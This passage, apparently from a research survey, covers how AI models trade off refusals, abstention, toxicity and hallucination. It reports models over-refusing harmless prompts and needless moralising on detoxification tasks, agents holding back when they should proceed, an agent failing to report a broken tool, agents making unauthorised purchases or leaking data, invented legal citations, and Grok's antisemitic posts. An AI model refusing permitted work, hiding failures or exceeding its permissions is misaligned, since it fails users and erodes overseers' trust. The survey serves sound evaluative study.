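Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened six models in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an older test, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in the harder FalseReject set. On the difficult part of OR-Bench, most of Opus 5's refusals came from a separate classifier and not from the model, so making the model less cautious wouldn't prevent them.

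AI agents also stop when they should continue. In the workplace tasks of *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have stopped. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrongly held back more often with high reasoning (33.9% of the time) than with minimal reasoning (16.1%).

Over-refusal can even interfere with removing toxicity. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful or offensive posts without the toxicity, as developers do when they clean training data. Depending on the model and the dataset, 3% to 32% of the replies were refusals or contained needless moralising. Posts about nationality, religion and politics were especially likely to trigger such replies. Translating the English posts into Chinese,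 rewriting them there and translating them back cut the rate from 11.78% to 1.09%. This simple workaround also suggests that the models were reacting to the English wording, since the task was the same.

Developers can also address over-refusal during training. Safe-completion training scores the reply instead of the request. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a judge model to detect refusals of harmless prompts, so that answering them earns a higher reward.

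### Coverage and risk

For hallucination, the main cost of caution is unanswered questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) measures this cost separately from the benefit:

coverage = answers given ÷ questions asked

risk = wrong answers ÷ answers given

A single score hides the trade-off because it assigns a fixed value to an abstention. For example, accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, and the net score counts it as halfway between a right answer and a wrong one.

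Jha and colleagues' medical exam results for Qwen3 4B show the trade-off. Each row is a separately trained version of the model.

| Reward for abstaining | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 100% | 39% |
| −0.25 | 93% | 35% |
| 0 | 83% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 17% |

For every 100 questions, the model in the bottom row gives 29 fewer wrong answers and 13 fewer right answers than the model in the top row. This is a good trade if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good.

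Keeping risk very low means answering far fewer questions. *Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (2026) cites an experiment on questions about images that limited risk to 1%. With ordinary confidence scores, the system could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions. A trained selector roughly doubled this, to 15.6%.

A better signal of uncertainty lets a model reach the same accuracy while withholding fewer answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that using a signal from a second model to choose which 20% of MMLU questions to answer brought accuracy close to 100%. Choosing 20% by a measure of the first model's own uncertainty left accuracy much closer to its level on the full test.

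Coverage also depends on the prompt, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing which prompt was used. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well models spot invented references, rewording the prompt raised the share of cases that Claude Sonnet called uncertain from 2.0% to 8.7%.

### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

The right coverage depends on what each outcome costs the user. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the mathematics of this choice to work by Chow in 1970. If a correct answer costs nothing, the system should answer when:

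chance of error < cost of no answer ÷ cost of a wrong answer

Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a small child. On an invented scale of harm, a wrong dose scores 100 and no answer scores 2, because the parent then has to phone a pharmacist. The system should answer only if its chance of error is below 2%. For someone trying to remember the title of a film, a wrong guess might score 2 and no answer 1, so the system should guess if its chance of error is below 50%.

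Some medical questions call for less caution. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), three models ranked the correct disease first in 21% to 28% of rare-disease cases. Even a high error rate can be acceptable here, because a specialist can rule out wrong suggestions with further tests and a correct one might end a long search. Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all of these cases, but the refusals came from a block that acted before the model wrote anything, so they weren't a sign that it was unsure.

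In August 2026, a month after that study, Anthropic announced an update that made Fable 5 switch to a weaker model about 85% less often on biology questions (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The company still deliberately accepts some false alarms. For the later Fable 5.1, it chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, knowing its classifiers would block some harmless uses. These safeguards target dangerous knowledge rather than toxicity or hallucination, but they show how much useful output strict safeguards can block.

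### The six approaches compared

The figures below come from different models and years, so they give only a rough idea of scale. Training-based approaches needn't slow down answers, because they change the model before anyone uses it.

| Where the repair belongs | Access needed | Cost in training | Delay per answer | Main side effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training data | Data and weights | Welbl and colleagues: about 5 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips for 1.4 billion parameters | None needed | Welbl and colleagues: larger losses on text by and about minorities | Controlled comparisons, but on small models |
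| Written rules | Weights | Chen and colleagues: about 2,400 examples for an early Claude Opus 4.8 | None needed | Chen and colleagues: needless refusals | Good for abuse, including on a leading model; weaker for misinformation |
| The reward for admitting ignorance | Weights | Pan and colleagues: reinforcement learning on 656 questions | None needed | Jha and colleagues: fewer right answers | Several experiments, mostly on models of up to 8 billion parameters |
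| The model's internals | Weights and activations | Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues: 96 example sentences | Almost none for a fixed steering vector | Xu and colleagues: larger losses on text that mentions minorities | Many tests, with results that vary between models |
| Word choice during generation | Logits | Liu and colleagues: three minutes of fine-tuning for a toxic guide | Liu and colleagues: 2 to 3.5 times as long | Xu and colleagues: larger losses on African American English | Confirmed by human judges on GPT-2; few tests on recent models |
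| Checks outside the model | Text only | None for a rented service; Hartmann and colleagues list Microsoft's at $0.40 per 1,000 calls | *Meet, Compare, or Abstain*: two model calls per question in an economical retrieval system | Chance and Chang: flagging of reclaimed slurs | Good for facts, including on 2026 models; weaker for implicit hate |

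## What deployed systems show

The companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combine several of these approaches in each product and publish scores for the result. The scores indicate how often current models go wrong, but it is seldom possible to tell from them which method caused an improvement, because a new release usually changes the data, the training and the filters at once.

### Wrong answers on AA-Omniscience

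AA-Omniscience tests models on difficult factual questions without access to search. On version 1.1, from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 11% for the later Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. At the time, Google offered the two Gemini models only to selected users.

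The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are false. Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% and a net score of 48, so it gave about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions.

The table gives the same conversion for four models, using the rounded scores that Artificial Analysis publishes. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model.

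| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4 to 5 | about 38 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | about 2 | about 50 | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | about 22 | about 10 | about 70% | 46 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, although Fable gave 20 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones. If each error subtracted three points instead of one, Argon would score 42 and Fable 2. A parent asking about a dose of medicine should prefer Argon, and someone trying to remember a film title, Fable.

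Carbon answered about 12 more questions per 100 than Argon did, and got 10 more right. Its higher hallucination rate therefore doesn't mean that Google simply let it guess more.

None of this shows how Google made Argon so cautious. Google could have rewarded the model for abstaining or added a check on its confidence before it answers. Argon may also just be better at following the benchmark's instruction to prefer abstaining over a wrong answer. In Kalai and colleagues' test, stating a penalty for errors was enough to raise models' net scores. Ordinary users rarely give such an instruction, so Argon may guess more often in a normal chat than on the benchmark.

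GPT-6 Astra's score is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI has argued that benchmarks should stop rewarding guesses, yet Astra still guessed wrongly instead of abstaining on half the questions it didn't get right. OpenAI may have failed to train Astra to abstain, or it may have preferred the extra correct answers that come with guessing.

### The same model on two editions of the test

A hallucination rate also depends on the edition of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, reported a rate of 15% for Argon, with an accuracy of 50% and a net score of 42, so the model gave about 8 wrong answers per 100 questions. Four weeks later, its rate on the new edition was 4%, with about 2 wrong answers per 100. GPT-6 Astra's rate changed only from 51% to 50%.

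Artificial Analysis explains that version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. That can hardly explain Argon's improvement, because dropping questions Argon answered correctly would leave its hallucination rate unchanged, since the rate excludes those questions. Some other change to the questions or the grading may be responsible, or Google may have updated the model. On the same edition, Carbon's hallucination rate is nearly three times Argon's, but anyone who compared Carbon's 11% with Argon's old 15% would conclude that Carbon hallucinates less.

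News coverage can introduce errors. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Carbon a much lower rate than Artificial Analysis does. With an accuracy of 58%, a rate of 4.2% would mean fewer than 2 wrong answers per 100 questions and a net score of 56, but Carbon's net score was 54. Voss probably attributed Argon's figure to Carbon.

### OpenAI's tests on conversations with known errors

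OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in late October 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* describes it as a fast, efficient model for everyday office work. Crónica Viva's *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra, con mejor comprensión visual y menos errores factuales* (2026) reports that its error rate was 16.7%, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, on an internal OpenAI benchmark with both models set to a low level of reasoning.

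The benchmark was probably the one that OpenAI uses for all its recent models, which also appears in its safety document for Terra, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error, and removes the personal details. It then measures how often the new model makes any error in its reply, and how often it repeats the reported error.

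OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use. For comparison, its GPT-5-era chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers ordinary conversations with web access. OpenAI found that 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%.

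A test built from past errors also tends to favour new models. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 10% of questions wrong, though not all the same ones. If a developer collects 100 questions that the old model got wrong and asks both models again, the old one will probably fail most of them and the new one about 10. The new model looks far better, although the two are equally accurate. How much this helped GPT-6.1 Terra depends on which models produced the reported errors.

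The low reasoning setting may also have contributed to the drop. When OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, errors fell most at low settings. A drop of 37 percentage points is still too big to dismiss, and Terra is very likely more accurate than its predecessor, but users won't necessarily see two thirds fewer errors.

Another OpenAI test measures whether a model reports that it couldn't do something. The model gets a task that requires a web search, but the search tool is broken. At the highest level of reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran this test without the instructions its products normally include to discourage such behaviour, so the improvement comes from the model itself.

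It is hard to tell which part of Astra's training produced its results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the alignment work ranged from the make-up of the pretraining data to the grading of replies during reinforcement learning, so advocates of cleaner data and advocates of better rewards could both cite Astra as a success.

### Hateful and harassing replies

OpenAI tests for hate and harassment with difficult prompts based on conversations that earlier models handled badly. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the GPT-5.6 models did about as well on these prompts as their predecessors. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in every category of harmful content. On prompts that combine text with images, Astra did slightly worse on hate, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

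A second method gives a better idea of what users encounter. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated its use in three steps:

1. Take a sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5.
2. Delete the last reply in each and have the new model write another.
3. Use an automatic grader to count the new replies that break a policy.

About 8.6 in every 100,000 replies broke the harassment policy. Any one user would rarely see such a reply, but a billion replies would include about 86,000 of them. GPT-5.5's simulated rate was not significantly different.

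When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 the same way and compared the results with that model's real conversations, the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and by more for the rarest faults. The grader is a larger source of doubt, because OpenAI concedes that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, and automatic graders often miss implicit hate. The sample also left out conversations that included images and those from users who don't let OpenAI train on their data.

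OpenAI runs the difficult prompts without its outside safeguards, and the simulation counts what the model writes before any filter acts, so the low rate of harassment isn't due to a guard model. But the tests don't separate the effects of OpenAI's other choices. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce harmful content in the training data, then trains the model to reason about the company's written policies. In deployment, it adds classifiers that read the activations of Sol and Terra on sensitive subjects and can stop a reply midway, and it scans some conversations for text to block.

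To measure what a safeguard adds, a company has to run the same test with and without it. OpenAI did this for a set of instructions about when an AI agent must ask the user's permission. The test covered unauthorised purchases, leaked data and similar accidents in simulated office work, not abuse or invented facts. The instructions reduced the share of runs with such accidents from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, because training had already dealt with most of them. Published figures for a filter or a prompt could also go out of date when a new model is released.

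Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise treats training, safeguards during use and monitoring after launch as separate layers. Its tests of safeguards against misuse cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, so they don't show how well Google's filters handle abusive language or why Argon's hallucination rate is low.

### News answers with access to the web

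Companies choose which of their own tests to publish, so studies by outsiders are a useful check. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union published a BBC-led study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% contained major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Some answers named Francis as pope after Leo XIV had succeeded him.

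All four assistants could search the web, so the study is good evidence that retrieval, as companies had built it by mid-2025, left many errors. It doesn't show how many errors retrieval prevented, because the journalists didn't ask the assistants the same questions with search turned off. Fan and colleagues made that comparison in *HalluHard* and found that search usually reduced errors, though many remained.

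Gemini did worst by far, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. A year later, Google's models had the two lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. The models had changed completely by then, but the tests also measure different skills, since a model that is good at recognising gaps in its memory can still attribute a claim to the wrong newspaper.

### Invented cases in court

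Court records document some of the damage hallucination does. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 for briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The count is second-hand, and Voss's mistake about Carbon is a reason for some caution.

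Even an exact count of court cases involving AI-invented citations wouldn't show that models were getting worse. If lawyers used AI for ten times as many filings as the year before, an eightfold rise in cases would mean that the rate per filing had fallen. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented citations, which can raise the count. However, a tracker misses every fabrication that nobody noticed.

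These records provide even less evidence about methods. Court reports often don't establish which model a lawyer used, whether it had access to search, or whether anyone checked the draft. Invented cases are also overrepresented because they are easier to expose than misstatements of real cases, which were most of what Magesh and colleagues found in legal research tools. If lawyers moved from plain chatbots to those tools, the number of invented cases could fall sharply while many false statements of law went unnoticed.

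Companies can still be held liable for false output when their systems use retrieval. In May 2026, according to Voss, a court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, because it treated them as Google's own statements. One ruling can't show how often such errors happen, but it gives companies a financial reason to prefer systems that abstain over ones that make confident mistakes.

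### Grok's abusive posts

In most of these cases, nobody outside the company can tell what caused a change in behaviour. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, is a partial exception. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in public replies on the social network X. xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to the software around the language model, which it said was independent of the model itself.

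According to xAI, the update restored old instructions for about 16 hours. The instructions were to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok echoed them. xAI then removed the instructions.

If that account is right, the same weights produced ordinary replies under one set of instructions and praise for Hitler under another. This fits the evidence from DPO that training often suppresses a model's capacity for abuse without removing it. It also shows that a few sentences of instructions can greatly change a model's output. A prompt asking for respectful language is among the easiest ways to reduce toxic text, but a careless edit to the prompt can undo its effect as easily.

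The incident doesn't show whether a different kind of training would have held up better. Testing that would require giving the same instructions and posts to a model trained differently, such as one pretrained on repaired text or one trained on written rules. The explanation also comes from xAI, which had an interest in clearing its model. But whatever the cause, a filter on outgoing posts could probably have blocked much of the open praise of Hitler, because toxicity classifiers handle such explicit text best.
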